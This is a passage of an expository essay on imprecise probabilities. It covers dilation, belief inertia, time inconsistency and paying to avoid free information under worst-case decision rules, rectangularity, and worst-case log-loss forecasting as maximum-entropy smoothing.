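
In 2010, the philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue that imprecise credences are irrational. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White writes a proposition you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the markings that show which side is heads, then tosses the coin. It lands with the proposition showing, so it has landed heads exactly when the proposition is true. If your credence in the proposition covers everything from 0 to 1, your credence in heads now widens from 1/2 to that same range. The same would have happened if the negation had been showing.

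White finds this absurd for two reasons. First, a sentence about which you know nothing seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed. Second, dilation seems to violate the Reflection Principle, which says that if you know what your credence will be tomorrow, you should have that credence today. You know that your credence in heads will soon range from 0 to 1, so by this principle it should already do so, but before the toss a credence of 1/2 is plainly right.

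James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise credences, replied in 2011 that the match is relevant. It is strong evidence for heads if the proposition is probably true and strong evidence against heads if it is probably false, and you don't know which. The algebra in the Lima example supports him. Every distribution gives rain the same probability after a match as before, and once the agent knows that H and E are both true or both false, she must have the same credence in each. So she could keep her credence in heads at exactly 0.5 only by deciding that the chance of rain was also exactly 0.5, and nothing her friend told her would justify that.

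The feeling that a match must be irrelevant is also unreliable when credences are precise. If the agent knows that the chance of rain is 0.8, learning of a match should raise her credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.8. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart and Titelbaum suggest that dilation seems strange because people have poor intuitions about learning that one thing is true if and only if another is.

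Reflection is harder to deal with. Every distribution in the set satisfies it, and the two possible future sets differ even when both give heads a range from 0 to 1. After White's coin lands, every distribution assigns probability 1 to whichever side is showing, the proposition or its negation. Defenders of imprecise credences conclude that you do not know in advance which belief state you will have. Topey disagrees in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, arguing that Joyce's account and Reflection together can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so Joyce's side must either find a good reason to reject Reflection or accept precise credences in White's case. The defence fails for any quantity that depends only on the range. With White's coin, the most a worst-case agent will pay for the ticket on heads falls from $50 to nothing whichever side is showing.

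### Do the examples equivocate?

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, argue that the most striking examples are striking because the word "independent" is ambiguous. With a single distribution, two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities, or equivalently, if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. With a set of distributions, these conditions are no longer equivalent. Two events are completely stochastically independent if the product rule holds for every distribution in the set. One event is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning whether the first happened leaves the second's range of probabilities unchanged, which is a weaker condition.

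Their example of the difference is a thick coin that lands on its black face with probability 0.3, on its white face with probability 0.3, and on its edge with probability 0.4. An announcer reports the colour, but when the coin lands on its edge, he picks a colour to report by a rule we don't know. The probability that he says "black" on the second toss is between 0.3 and 0.7, and hearing his first report does not change this range. But he might repeat his first answer whenever the coin lands on its edge the second time, so the two reports need not be stochastically independent.

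If two events are completely stochastically independent, neither can dilate the other. In the Lima example, the coin and the weather are independent in this sense, but the coin and the match are independent only when e = 0.5. Someone who infers that a match is irrelevant because the coin is independent of the weather has confused these two claims. This part of the argument is convincing and explains much of what seems puzzling about White's example.

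Pedersen and Wheeler say that White and Joyce are each partly right. They agree with Joyce that the coin and the match are dependent, but say that an agent may still treat the match as irrelevant and keep her credence in heads at 1/2. They call dilation improper when it comes from a set of probabilities that doesn't reflect everything the agent knows about how events are related. They think Joyce was wrong to believe that the theory forced him to dilate.

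This compromise is less convincing. If every distribution gives heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after learning of a match, then heads and a match are independent in every distribution. Seeing the coin could not change the probability of a match, although Pedersen and Wheeler say that it should. They acknowledge that they need to construct the joint distributions differently for learning of a match and for seeing the coin.

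They also give a betting argument, which they credit to Clark Glymour. An agent repeatedly tosses a fair coin while an opponent tosses one whose bias he has chosen. When the two coins match, she wins a euro if she correctly guesses how they landed, and loses a euro if she is wrong. If she guesses by tossing another fair coin, her expected loss is zero whatever the bias. If she guesses in any other way and the opponent knows it, he can choose a bias that bankrupts her.

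This applies the worst-case rule, and it shows that guessing at random is safe, but not that 1/2 is the right credence. If the opponent's coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, in the long run 80 percent of the matches are heads, and a forecaster who says 50 percent every time is badly calibrated. Guessing at random protects the agent's money by ignoring a frequency she doesn't know, so her guesses will mislead anyone who reads them as forecasts.

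In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider two other ways to avoid dilation: changing the rule for updating a set, and allowing only sets that never dilate. Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability is an example of the first. It always uses the most precise estimate available, which prevents dilation but, as Pedersen and Wheeler note, conflicts with conditioning. The second option is very restrictive because of the theorem about coins.

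### When the whole set spreads out

In a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis said that dilation reveals uncertainty rather than creating it. In the Lima example, the probability that the coin lands heads and it rained is between 0.15 and 0.40 from the start. Someone who considers only the coin doesn't see this imprecision until the friend's report links the coin to the weather.

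Stewart and Nielsen's *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* gives a way to check whether the whole set has become more spread out. It defines the set's diameter as the greatest total variation distance between any two of its distributions. An observation distends the set if every possible result increases the diameter. In the Lima example, the distributions differ by up to 0.5 on the probability of rain, so the diameter starts at 0.5, and it is still 0.5 after a match or a mismatch. The set has therefore not distended, even though the range for heads has widened.

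Conversely, an observation can move the distributions in a set further apart without dilating any event. Suppose there are four possible worlds, to which one distribution gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and another gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The probabilities they give to any event differ by at most 0.1. If an observation reveals that the true world is one of the first two, the greatest difference rises to 0.167, and if it is one of the last two, to 0.107. The difference grows in both cases, but Stewart and Nielsen show that no observation dilates any event in this example.

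David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that Bayesians who roughly agree about what is possible expect their opinions to merge as they share more and more evidence. They measured agreement by total variation distance, so the opposite of merging is distention, although several writers had presented it as dilation. Even opinions that eventually merge can distend in the short run. An experimenter may therefore be able to choose a study that drives people with different priors further apart whatever the result.

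Distention also depends on how one measures disagreement. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the two distributions over four worlds start 0.069 apart and move closer whichever result occurs, to 0.057 or 0.035. Stewart and Nielsen therefore urge caution in drawing general lessons from either effect.

### Belief inertia

An agent with no evidence might think it honest to start with the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this range vacuous. No amount of ordinary evidence can narrow it, a problem known as belief inertia. The robust Bayesian who admitted every prior for a coin's bias, and so always estimated 1/2, had this problem. It also arises with only two hypotheses.

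Suppose a coin is either type A, which lands heads three times in four, or type B, which lands heads one time in four, and that the set of distributions includes every probability of type A from 0 to 1. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of type A by 3, so ten heads in a row multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A distribution that started at 1/2 now gives type A a probability close to 1. One that started at 1 in 59,050 has only reached 1/2, and others started so low that they are still close to 0. The set still covers the whole range from 0 to 1, even though Bayesian updating has raised the probability of type A in every distribution strictly between the two extremes.

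The statistician Peter Walley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was untroubled by this. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions, but that a nearly vacuous range could work well. If the agent starts with a range from 0.01 to 0.99, for example, ten heads raise the lower end to 0.998. Susanna Rinard goes further than Walley and argues that a vacuous range is never a legitimate state of belief.

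It is hard to choose where the range should start. Ten heads raise a lower end of 1 in 10,000 only to 0.86, and a lower end of 1 in a million only to 0.06. The agent has no evidence favoring either starting point, and avoiding arbitrary numbers was a large part of the reason for using a range. Castro and Hart use the threat of inertia to argue against the view that an agent's set should contain every prior consistent with her evidence.

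Another repair, inspired by work by Nic Wilson and Marco Cattaneo, changes the learning rule so that the agent discards distributions that gave the data a very low probability and conditions the rest. For example, she might keep only those that gave the ten heads at least a tenth of the probability that the best one did. This removes every distribution that started below about 0.1, and the lower end rises above 0.9998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the details still need work. One difficulty is that if she discards distributions permanently and the next ten tosses are all tails, her range will run from about 0.1 to 1, although ten heads and ten tails favour neither type. If the tails had come first, it would run from 0 to about 0.9.

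## Changing plans and avoiding free information: a two-bit prediction problem

In the Lima example, an agent who followed the worst-case rule had a reason to stop her friend from speaking. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) analyse a smaller problem that shows exactly how much such an agent would give up to avoid receiving information.

An agent must predict a bit Y and loses one point if she is wrong. She knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before she predicts, she sees another bit, X, but has no idea how X relates to Y. It may be a copy of Y, the opposite of Y, or unrelated noise. Her ambiguity set contains every joint distribution of X and Y in which Y is 1 with probability 2/3.

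Suppose she makes a plan before seeing X. If she plans to predict 1 whatever X is, her expected loss is 1/3 under every distribution in the set. No plan has a better worst case, because X might be noise, and then the expected loss is at least 1/3 under any plan. Always predicting 1 is therefore optimal under the worst-case rule.

Now suppose she sees that X is 0 and conditions every distribution on this. Y is certainly 0 if X is a copy of it, and certainly 1 if X is its opposite. The probability that Y is 1 has dilated from exactly 2/3 to the whole range from 0 to 1, so either prediction could be certain to fail. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin, her expected loss is 1/2 in every case, so the coin toss now minimizes her worst-case expected loss. The same happens if she sees that X is 1.

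This is time inconsistency, because the plan that was best before the observation is no longer best after it, though nothing unforeseen has happened. A prediction of 1 fails if X is 0 and a copy, or if X is 1 and the opposite. So the agent worries that X is a copy after seeing 0 and that it is the opposite after seeing 1, whereas when she made her plan, she took into account that X couldn't be both a copy and the opposite.

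If she foresees all this, she will prefer not to look. Looking leads to a coin toss and an expected loss of 1/2, while not looking leads to a loss of 1/3. She would therefore accept up to 1/6 of a point of extra loss to keep X hidden. If a wrong prediction cost $100, she would pay up to $16.67 to avoid seeing X, even though she could have looked and ignored it.

Her forecasts would change too. If she had to state a probability and her loss were the Brier score, she would report 2/3 before looking and 1/2 afterwards, whatever the value of X. As in the Lima example, no single distribution in her set changes this way. The drift appears only when she uses the worst-case rule to reduce the set to a single number, so it affects her decisions and forecasts but not the distributions themselves.

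### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent with a single distribution never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she acts:

$$\sum_{x} P(x)\,\min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_P[L(a,Y)\mid X=x]\ \le\ \min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_P[L(a,Y)]$$

The left side is the expected loss of an agent who sees X and then picks the best action for that value. The right side is the expected loss of an agent who acts without looking. An agent who looks can still take the action she would have taken without looking, so she cannot expect to do worse. Suppose X is 1 with probability 2/3, and Y is 1 with probability 5/6 when X is 1 and with probability 1/3 when X is 0. Without looking, the agent predicts that Y is 1 and has an expected loss of 1/3. If she looks, she predicts that Y equals X, and her expected loss falls to 2/9.

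The proof works only if both sides use the same distribution. With a set of distributions, the worst case after X = 0 may come from one distribution and the worst case after X = 1 from another, and together they can be worse than any single distribution allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld sent Good an example of dilation after his paper appeared, and that he mentioned their letter in a 1974 follow-up. In 2008, Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that agents with imprecise credences may in effect pay to avoid free evidence.

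Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, finds that changing plans and avoiding information are closely connected for a broad class of cautious preferences. Among agents with these preferences, those who never want to avoid information are exactly those who satisfy one half of the requirement that their earlier and later preferences agree.

Even with a single distribution, Good's theorem assumes that looking does not alter the odds, which may be false if an opponent notices that the agent has looked. It also assumes that the agent is certain she will condition on what she sees. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent who doubts this may be rationally required to refuse free and relevant evidence. The two-bit agent, by contrast, knows how she will update, but she expects her own decision rule to make poor use of the result.

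### A bookie who chooses early or late

Grünwald and Halpern explain the change of plan by imagining that the agent plays against a bookie who wins whatever she loses. They describe two games, which differ only in when the bookie chooses a distribution from the ambiguity set.

In the early game, the agent's opponent chooses a distribution before anyone sees X. Chance then draws X from that distribution, both players see it, the agent predicts, and chance draws Y. Her best strategy is to always predict 1, and it is still best after she sees X.

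In the late game, both players see X before the bookie chooses a distribution. He can choose the one in which X is a copy of the other bit when X is 0, and the one in which it is the opposite when X is 1. The agent's best strategy is to toss a coin, whether she decides before or after seeing X. Seeing X hurts her in this game because the bookie sees it too and can make better use of it.

In both games the worst-case strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, concluded that there is no time inconsistency and that the agent only has to be careful about which game she is playing. The 2014 paper instead acknowledges that the example meets the formal definition of time inconsistency, but finds "no real inconsistency" in it.

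This explains where the two policies come from, but it does not justify planning for the early game and then acting as if in the late one. Seeing X gives the agent no reason to think that the bookie waited for it before choosing a distribution. Acting as if she were in the late game also means giving up her knowledge that Y is 1 two-thirds of the time. If the bookie chooses a copy whenever X is 0 and the opposite whenever X is 1, then Y is 0 every time, even though each distribution he chooses makes Y = 1 twice as likely as Y = 0. So if she really knows how often Y is 1, she is in the early game and should predict 1 after seeing X. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most agents face no bookie and know only that the true distribution is somewhere in the set, but that description also fits the early game.

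The loss from confusing the games can be much larger than 1/6. Another of their examples has only two distributions, A and B. With one choice of numbers, X is 0 with probability 0.99 under A and 0.01 under B. Under A, Y is 1 with probability 0.99 when X is 0 and 0.01 when X is 1, and under B these probabilities are reversed. Y is 1 about 98 percent of the time under both distributions, so an agent who always predicts 1 is wrong about 2 percent of the time. If she instead sees that X is 0 and conditions each distribution separately, A gives Y = 1 a probability of 0.99 and B gives it 0.01. Under the worst-case rule she then tosses a coin and is wrong half the time, because she has overlooked that X = 0 was 99 times more likely under A. The learning rule suggested as a cure for belief inertia, which discards distributions that fitted the evidence badly, would remove B here, and she would predict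 1.

### Rectangularity and what it costs

An agent can avoid time inconsistency if her ambiguity set has the right shape. For a set 𝒫 of joint distributions of X and Y, Grünwald and Halpern define a larger set, its hull:

$$\langle\mathcal{P}\rangle=\{P:\ P_X\in\mathcal{P}_X\ \text{ and }\ P(\cdot\mid X=x)\in\mathcal{P}\mid X=x\ \text{ whenever } P(X=x)>0\}$$

Here P_X is the marginal distribution of X, which gives the probability of each value of X, and 𝒫_X contains the marginals of all the distributions in 𝒫. The set 𝒫 | X = x contains each distribution in 𝒫 conditioned on X = x. A member of the hull combines the marginal from one distribution in 𝒫, the probabilities given X = 0 from another and the probabilities given X = 1 from a third. The set 𝒫 is rectangular if it already contains every such combination, so that 𝒫 = ⟨𝒫⟩. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave the condition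 its general form in 2003.

When there are finitely many outcomes and actions, rectangularity guarantees that an agent who makes the worst-case choice after each observation is also following a worst-case plan, whatever the loss function. If every distribution in the set also gives every observation some chance of occurring, every worst-case plan remains a worst-case choice after the observation. An agent with a rectangular set gains nothing by avoiding the observation, because a single distribution in the set contains both the worst case after X = 0 and the worst case after X = 1, so her plan already allows for both. Robust Markov decision processes, which a later section covers, often assume rectangularity so that an agent can plan one step at a time.

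In the two-bit problem, making the set of distributions rectangular increases the agent's loss. Under one distribution in the set, Y is 0 whenever X is 0, and under another, Y is 0 whenever X is 1. The rectangular hull must contain their combination, in which Y is always 0. It must also contain a distribution in which Y is always 1, and in fact it contains every joint distribution of X and Y. The agent therefore no longer knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3, and she tosses a coin whether or not she looks at X. This makes her consistent, but she loses 1/2 per prediction when she could have lost 1/3.

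Even a small set of distributions may have to grow in ways that contradict what the agent knows. Suppose she is sure that X is irrelevant to Y, but unsure whether the probability that Y = 1 is 1/3 or 2/3. To make her set rectangular, she must add a distribution in which that probability is 1/3 after X = 0 and 2/3 after X = 1. She must then treat X as possible evidence about Y, although she had ruled that out.

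Grünwald and Halpern also connect rectangularity to calibration, which they extend to an agent who announces a range of probabilities. She is calibrated if, over all the observations that lead her to announce a given range, her original set gives exactly that range. Conditioning is calibrated in this sense if the set is convex and rectangular. It is not calibrated in the two-bit problem, because the agent announces "anywhere from 0 to 1" after either value of X, while the probability that Y is 1 over both cases together is exactly 2/3. If she ignores X and keeps saying 2/3, she is calibrated.

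Rectangularity depends on what the agent is going to observe. In Ellsberg's urn, where red is the only colour with a known probability (1/3), the set is rectangular if the agent is about to learn whether the marble is red, but not if she is about to learn whether it is yellow. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) object that learning that a marble is not yellow is not unusual, and that a theory of rational choice should not exclude an observation merely because the theory has trouble with it.

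Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, justifies the restriction by arguing that plans concern the observations an agent expects, so consistency should apply only to those. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences may seem inconsistent to a theorist who assumes that she expects to learn only whether the marble is yellow. But she may also have thought she might learn the exact colour, or nothing at all. Hill shows that if she had expected only the one report, consistency would have required her set to be rectangular, and she would not have had Ellsberg's preferences. On this account, an agent turns down information only if accepting it would mean losing other information she had expected to receive.

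This helps when the theorist has misunderstood what the agent expects, but not in the case of the two-bit agent, who expects to see only X. She prefers to predict 1 before seeing X, and prefers the coin toss after seeing either value. Hill's principle implies that she should have started with different beliefs. But a doctor may know from hospital records that two-thirds of patients recover, and know nothing about how a new blood test relates to recovery. It is hard to see why ordering the test should require her to disregard the records.

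### Monty Hall with a fee

Ignoring X was the best plan in the two-bit problem because X might have been noise. Grünwald and Halpern prove more generally that some worst-case plan ignores X if, for any probabilities for Y that the set allows, the set includes a distribution with those probabilities in which X is independent of Y. A variant of the Monty Hall problem shows that conditioning on the evidence and ignoring it can both be wrong for a worst-case planner.

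A car is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. Monty Hall, the host, knows where the car is, and opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat. He then lets her switch to the other closed door. If the car is behind door 1, he can open either of the other doors, and she knows nothing about how he chooses.

If she always switches, she loses only when the car is behind door 1, so her expected loss is 1/3 whatever his habits are. Always switching is the worst-case plan, even if she has to pay a small fee to switch. A fee of 0.01 raises her expected loss to 0.343. If she ignores which door he opened, the best she can do is keep door 1, and her expected loss is 0.667.

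Conditioning gives a third policy. Suppose he opens door 2. If he always does so when he has a choice, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 3. If he never does so when he has a choice, it is certainly behind door 3. The probability of door 1 therefore lies between 0 and 1/2. The worst case for keeping door 1 is that the car is certainly behind door 3. The worst case for switching is that the two doors are equally likely, so that she pays the fee for nothing. The worst-case rule balances these dangers by having her switch half the time, for an expected loss of 0.505. (Grünwald and Halpern give the probability of switching as 1/(2 + ε) for a fee of ε, but their formula charges the fee only when a switch loses. If she pays on every switch, the probability is exactly 1/2.)

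As in the two-bit problem, she has guarded against two incompatible possibilities. Whichever door Monty opens, 2 or 3, she fears that he favours that one. Without the fee this does no harm, because always switching is still among the choices that are optimal in the worst case after she conditions. The fee breaks the tie in favour of a policy that is worse whatever his habits are.

### Keeping the plan or foreseeing the change

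An agent whose set is not rectangular needs a way to handle her own changes of mind. If she doesn't anticipate them, she can make choices that are worse in every possible outcome than an available alternative. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give an example using Ellsberg's urn. The agent can have a free ticket that pays $10 unless the marble is blue. For $1, she can instead have a ticket that pays $10 if the marble is yellow and, if she hears that it is not, lets her choose between red and blue. She plans to choose blue, because the ticket would then pay on yellow or blue, which together have a known probability of 2/3. This plan has a worst-case expected value of $5.67 after the fee, compared with $3.33 for the free ticket. But once she hears that the marble is not yellow, the probability of red is at least 1/3, while blue might be impossible, so she chooses red. She ends up paying $1 for a ticket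 that pays unless the marble is blue, which she could have had for free.

She can avoid this by keeping to her plan, as the early game recommends. The economists Hanany and Klibanoff have proposed that, after the observation, she discard the distributions that would make her abandon the plan, so that her later beliefs support it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that this makes her choices depend on sunk costs. Suppose she has a ticket that lets her bet $10 on red or blue if the marble is not yellow, and that pays nothing if it is. For $3 she can add a payment of $10 for yellow. She buys it and plans to bet on blue, but if the price were above $3.33, she would decline and plan to bet on red. Once she hears that the marble is not yellow, the extra payment is irrelevant, and she faces the same choice between red and blue whether or not she bought it. Yet she bets on blue if she bought it and on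 red if she did not. To justify betting on blue, she must disregard every urn with fewer than fifteen blue marbles, although she has learned nothing that rules those urns out.

This is a serious objection to choosing beliefs to fit a plan. It is weaker in the two-bit problem, where someone who predicts 1 after seeing X can justify her prediction by the known frequency of Y rather than by a fee she has already paid.

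The agent can instead accept that she will change her mind and plan around it. Economists call this sophistication, and it leads the two-bit agent to pay up to 1/6 not to look. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think she should be embarrassed, as should a statistician who refuses to look at all the data. They accept that it can be rational to limit one's own options to influence an opponent or resist an addiction. But here the agent is protecting herself from her own way of reasoning about uncertainty, which she is free to change. They suggest that people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a habit that works well in everyday life, where someone who offers a bet may know more or be able to change the odds. On this view, the two-bit agent's coin toss would be sensible if she were in the late game.

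Siniscalchi (2009) replies in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* that no principle of rationality requires the agent to be embarrassed about avoiding free information. The title refers to three things a theory cannot fully combine: freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and later choices that follow the earlier plan. Rectangularity restricts the attitudes, Hanany and Klibanoff let past events influence later choices, and Siniscalchi gives up the guarantee that the agent will follow her plan. On this account, she weighs the value of information against the value of being committed to a plan, and does not dislike information itself. In the two-bit problem, she would give up nothing to avoid seeing X if she could bind herself to predict 1, so the whole 1/6 is the value of commitment.

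Siniscalchi shows that the refusal is coherent, but this does not make it a good policy. If only the agent's own decision rule prevents her from predicting 1 after she looks, paying to avoid looking is an expensive way to work around that rule.

### Replacing the worst-case rule

Another option is to keep the set and change the decision rule. Levi proposed E-admissibility, which permits any act that has the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution in the set. In the two-bit problem, it permits the plan to always predict 1, which is best if X is noise. Predicting 1 is still best under that distribution after the agent sees X, so she may carry out her plan. More generally, if a plan is best under some distribution, each of its steps is still best under that distribution after any observation to which the distribution gives positive probability. E-admissibility therefore never forces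 an agent to abandon a permitted plan.

It does not force her to keep to one either. She may predict 0 after X = 0, because X might be a copy, and also after X = 1, because X might be the opposite. If she does both, she will always predict 0 and have an expected loss of 2/3. That plan is not optimal under any distribution in her set, so E-admissibility would have forbidden it in advance. She also loses the protection that made the worst-case rule attractive, because E-admissibility permits her to predict whatever X shows, which is best if X is a copy but wrong every time if X is the opposite.

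Adam Elga raised a similar problem in 2010, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, while bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Refusing A is best if heads is likely enough, and refusing B is best if tails is, so someone who considers each bet separately may refuse both. But accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise credences could forbid refusing both. Chandler, and separately Sahlin and Weirich, pointed to a kind of rule that does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele reply that a reasonable rule may permit refusing both, and that the rule which forbids it has counterintuitive results in other problems.

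## Forecasting under worst-case log loss: reporting the most uncertain distribution

The two-bit agent reported 2/3 before she looked and 1/2 afterwards. Each time she gave the probability closest to 1/2 that her set allowed. Forecasters who minimise worst-case log loss do something similar with any number of outcomes.

Log loss is −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave it 0.8 loses 0.22, one who gave it 0.2 loses 1.61, and one who gave it zero loses an infinite amount. If the true distribution is P and the forecaster reports P, her expected loss is the entropy of P:

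$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. If she reports some other distribution q, she loses more:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\log q(X)] = H(P) + D(P\,\|\,q)$$

The extra term D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative and is zero only if q = P, so log loss is a proper scoring rule.

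### Why the worst-case report has the highest entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that someone who knows only that the true distribution belongs to a certain set should adopt the member with the highest entropy. Grünwald and Dawid credit Flemming Topsøe with showing, in 1979, that this member also minimises worst-case log loss. The proof is short when there are finitely many outcomes and the set is convex and includes its boundary. Let P* be the member with the highest entropy.

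No report can guarantee an expected loss below H(P*), because the true distribution might be P*, and then every report has an expected loss of at least H(P*).

Reporting P* does guarantee H(P*). Take any other distribution P in the set. Since the set is convex, it also contains every mixture of P* and P. As the mixture starts to move from P* towards P, its entropy changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\log P^*(X)] - H(P^*)$$

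This rate cannot be positive, because no member of the set has a higher entropy than P*. So the expected loss from reporting P* is at most H(P*), whichever member is true. Any other report q has a higher worst-case expected loss, because its expected loss would be H(P*) + D(P*‖q) if P* were true.

The proof requires the set of possible distributions to be convex. Suppose a forecaster knows that the probability of rain is either 0.1 or 0.9. The two distributions have the same entropy, 0.325, but reporting either one gives an expected loss of 2.08 if the other is true. The report that minimizes her worst-case expected loss is 0.5, which she knows is wrong.

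The distortion comes from the maximum in the worst-case objective, not from log loss, which is a proper score. The maximum evaluates the forecaster's report under whichever distribution in the set gives it the highest expected loss, instead of under her own credence. She then does best by reporting the least favourable distribution, which may not match anything she believes. The driver's implied belief about ice had to be inferred from how often she fitted chains, whereas a worst-case forecaster publishes hers as her forecast.

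A forecaster who minimizes her worst-case loss may report different probabilities under different proper scores. Suppose a quantity can be 1, 2 or 3, and she knows only that its average is 2.5. Under worst-case log loss she reports probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Under the worst-case Brier score, which sums the squared errors over the three outcomes, she reports 0.083, 0.333 and 0.583. Someone with a single probability distribution in mind would report it under both scores. Grünwald and Dawid explain the difference by defining a separate entropy for each loss, so which distribution with that average is most uncertain depends on the score.

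### The point at which the data stop mattering

Suppose an event happened in 90 percent of past cases, and the forecaster allows for an error of up to 0.1 in that frequency. Her ambiguity set then holds every probability from 0.8 to 1. For any report above one half, the worst case is the lowest probability in the set, so she reports 0.8. This limits her expected log loss to 0.500, while reporting 0.9 could raise it to 0.545. If the true probability is 0.9, reporting 0.8 instead increases her expected loss by 0.037, and the events she calls 80 percent likely happen 90 percent of the time.

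If she allows for an error of 0.4 or more, her set includes 0.5, so she reports 0.5. With an allowed error of 0.1, a reader who knew her method could recover the observed frequency by adding 0.1 to her report. With an allowed error of 0.4, she reports 0.5 for every observed frequency from 0.1 to 0.9, so the reader can't tell which one she observed.

*A Unifying View of Distributionally Robust Optimization for Probability Smoothing* (Kurihara, Yamakawa and Izunaga, 2026) proves the general result. If the ambiguity set is convex, includes its boundary and contains at least one distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability, then exactly one report is optimal under worst-case log loss. That report is the distribution in the set with the highest entropy, and it gives every outcome a positive probability. Since the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of all, the forecaster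 reports it if and only if it is in the set. When the set contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the observed frequencies, she therefore reports the uniform distribution once the radius reaches the distance from those frequencies to the uniform distribution.

The radius at which the report becomes uniform depends on how the forecaster measures distance. In one example, four categories have observed frequencies of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. With Euclidean distance, the radius is 0.224. With optimal transport, which measures how much probability must move and how far, it is 0.167 if neighbouring categories are a third of a unit apart.

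As the radius grows, the forecast for a single category can move away from 0.25 before moving towards it. Under optimal transport, the probability of the second category first falls slightly below 0.20 and only later rises, because shifting probability from the second category to the first initially raises entropy the most for a given amount of transport.

With many categories, even a radius that looks small can make the forecaster disregard the data. Suppose that half of the 10,000 words in a vocabulary appeared equally often in a sample and the other half never appeared. The Euclidean distance from these frequencies to the uniform distribution is only 0.01. At that radius, the forecaster gives every word the same probability, whether or not it appeared in the sample.

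### What this kind of smoothing is good for

Forecasters have a practical reason to avoid reporting raw frequencies. A word sequence that never appeared in the training text has a raw frequency of zero, and a language model that assigned it zero probability would incur an infinite loss the first time the sequence occurred. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Distributionally Robust Optimization with q-Norm Ambiguity Sets* (Izunaga, Kurihara and colleagues, 2025) also mentions risk managers, who have to allow for catastrophes that have not happened yet.

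The classical remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds the same small number to the count of every category. Adding one to each count gives the Bayesian estimate under a prior that treats all distributions as equally likely. Worst-case log loss is an alternative that needs no prior. Izunaga and colleagues study ambiguity sets that limit the q-norm of the error vector. When q = 2, this norm is the Euclidean distance, and when q = ∞, it is the largest error in any one category.

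They prove that every category receives a positive probability and that categories with equal frequencies receive equal probabilities. For q strictly between 1 and infinity, a more frequent category receives a higher probability unless the report is uniform. This can fail at q = 1 and q = infinity. With observed frequencies of 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and an allowed error of 0.2 in each category, the report is 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30. The second and third categories receive the same probability, although the third occurred 1.5 times as often as the second.

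Izunaga and colleagues also show that the worst-case problem is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty:

$$\min_{x,\,\beta}\ \sum_j \hat p_j(-\log x_j) + \varepsilon\,\big\|-\log x - \beta\mathbf{1}\big\|_{q^*}$$

Here p̂ⱼ is the observed frequency of category j, xⱼ is the reported probability, ε is the radius, and q* satisfies 1/q + 1/q* = 1. The penalty grows as the log-probabilities spread out around a common baseline β. In the two-outcome example with an allowed error of 0.1, the penalty equals 0.1 times the gap between the two log-probabilities. Adding it has the same effect as changing the observed frequencies from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. A developer could therefore get a worst-case forecaster by adding this penalty to a training loss, without coding an opponent or an ambiguity set.

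Kurihara and colleagues tested how well such reports match the truth. They drew 50 or 100 observations from known distributions over 100 categories and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to each estimate. When neighbouring categories had similar probabilities, the optimal transport version did much better than Laplace smoothing. With 50 observations, its average divergence was 0.095, compared with 0.203 for Laplace smoothing. When the probabilities of neighbouring categories were unrelated, it did worse than Laplace smoothing. For the less sparse of two such distributions, its divergence was 0.397, compared with 0.306. The Euclidean version tied with Laplace smoothing in one of eight comparisons and did slightly worse in the other seven.

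So optimizing for the worst case alone brought no improvement in these tests. The gain came from knowing which categories resemble each other. Kurihara and colleagues also chose the strength of each method using a separate sample of 10,000 observations from the true distribution. A forecaster with that much data would hardly need smoothing, so those who do need it would have to guess the radius.

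### The Judy Benjamin problem

A forecaster who smooths a fixed set of frequencies can always go back to the original data. The distortion is more serious when she uses maximum entropy to revise her beliefs. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed this in 1981 with the Judy Benjamin problem, which Grove and Halpern (2013) analyse in detail in *Probability Update*.

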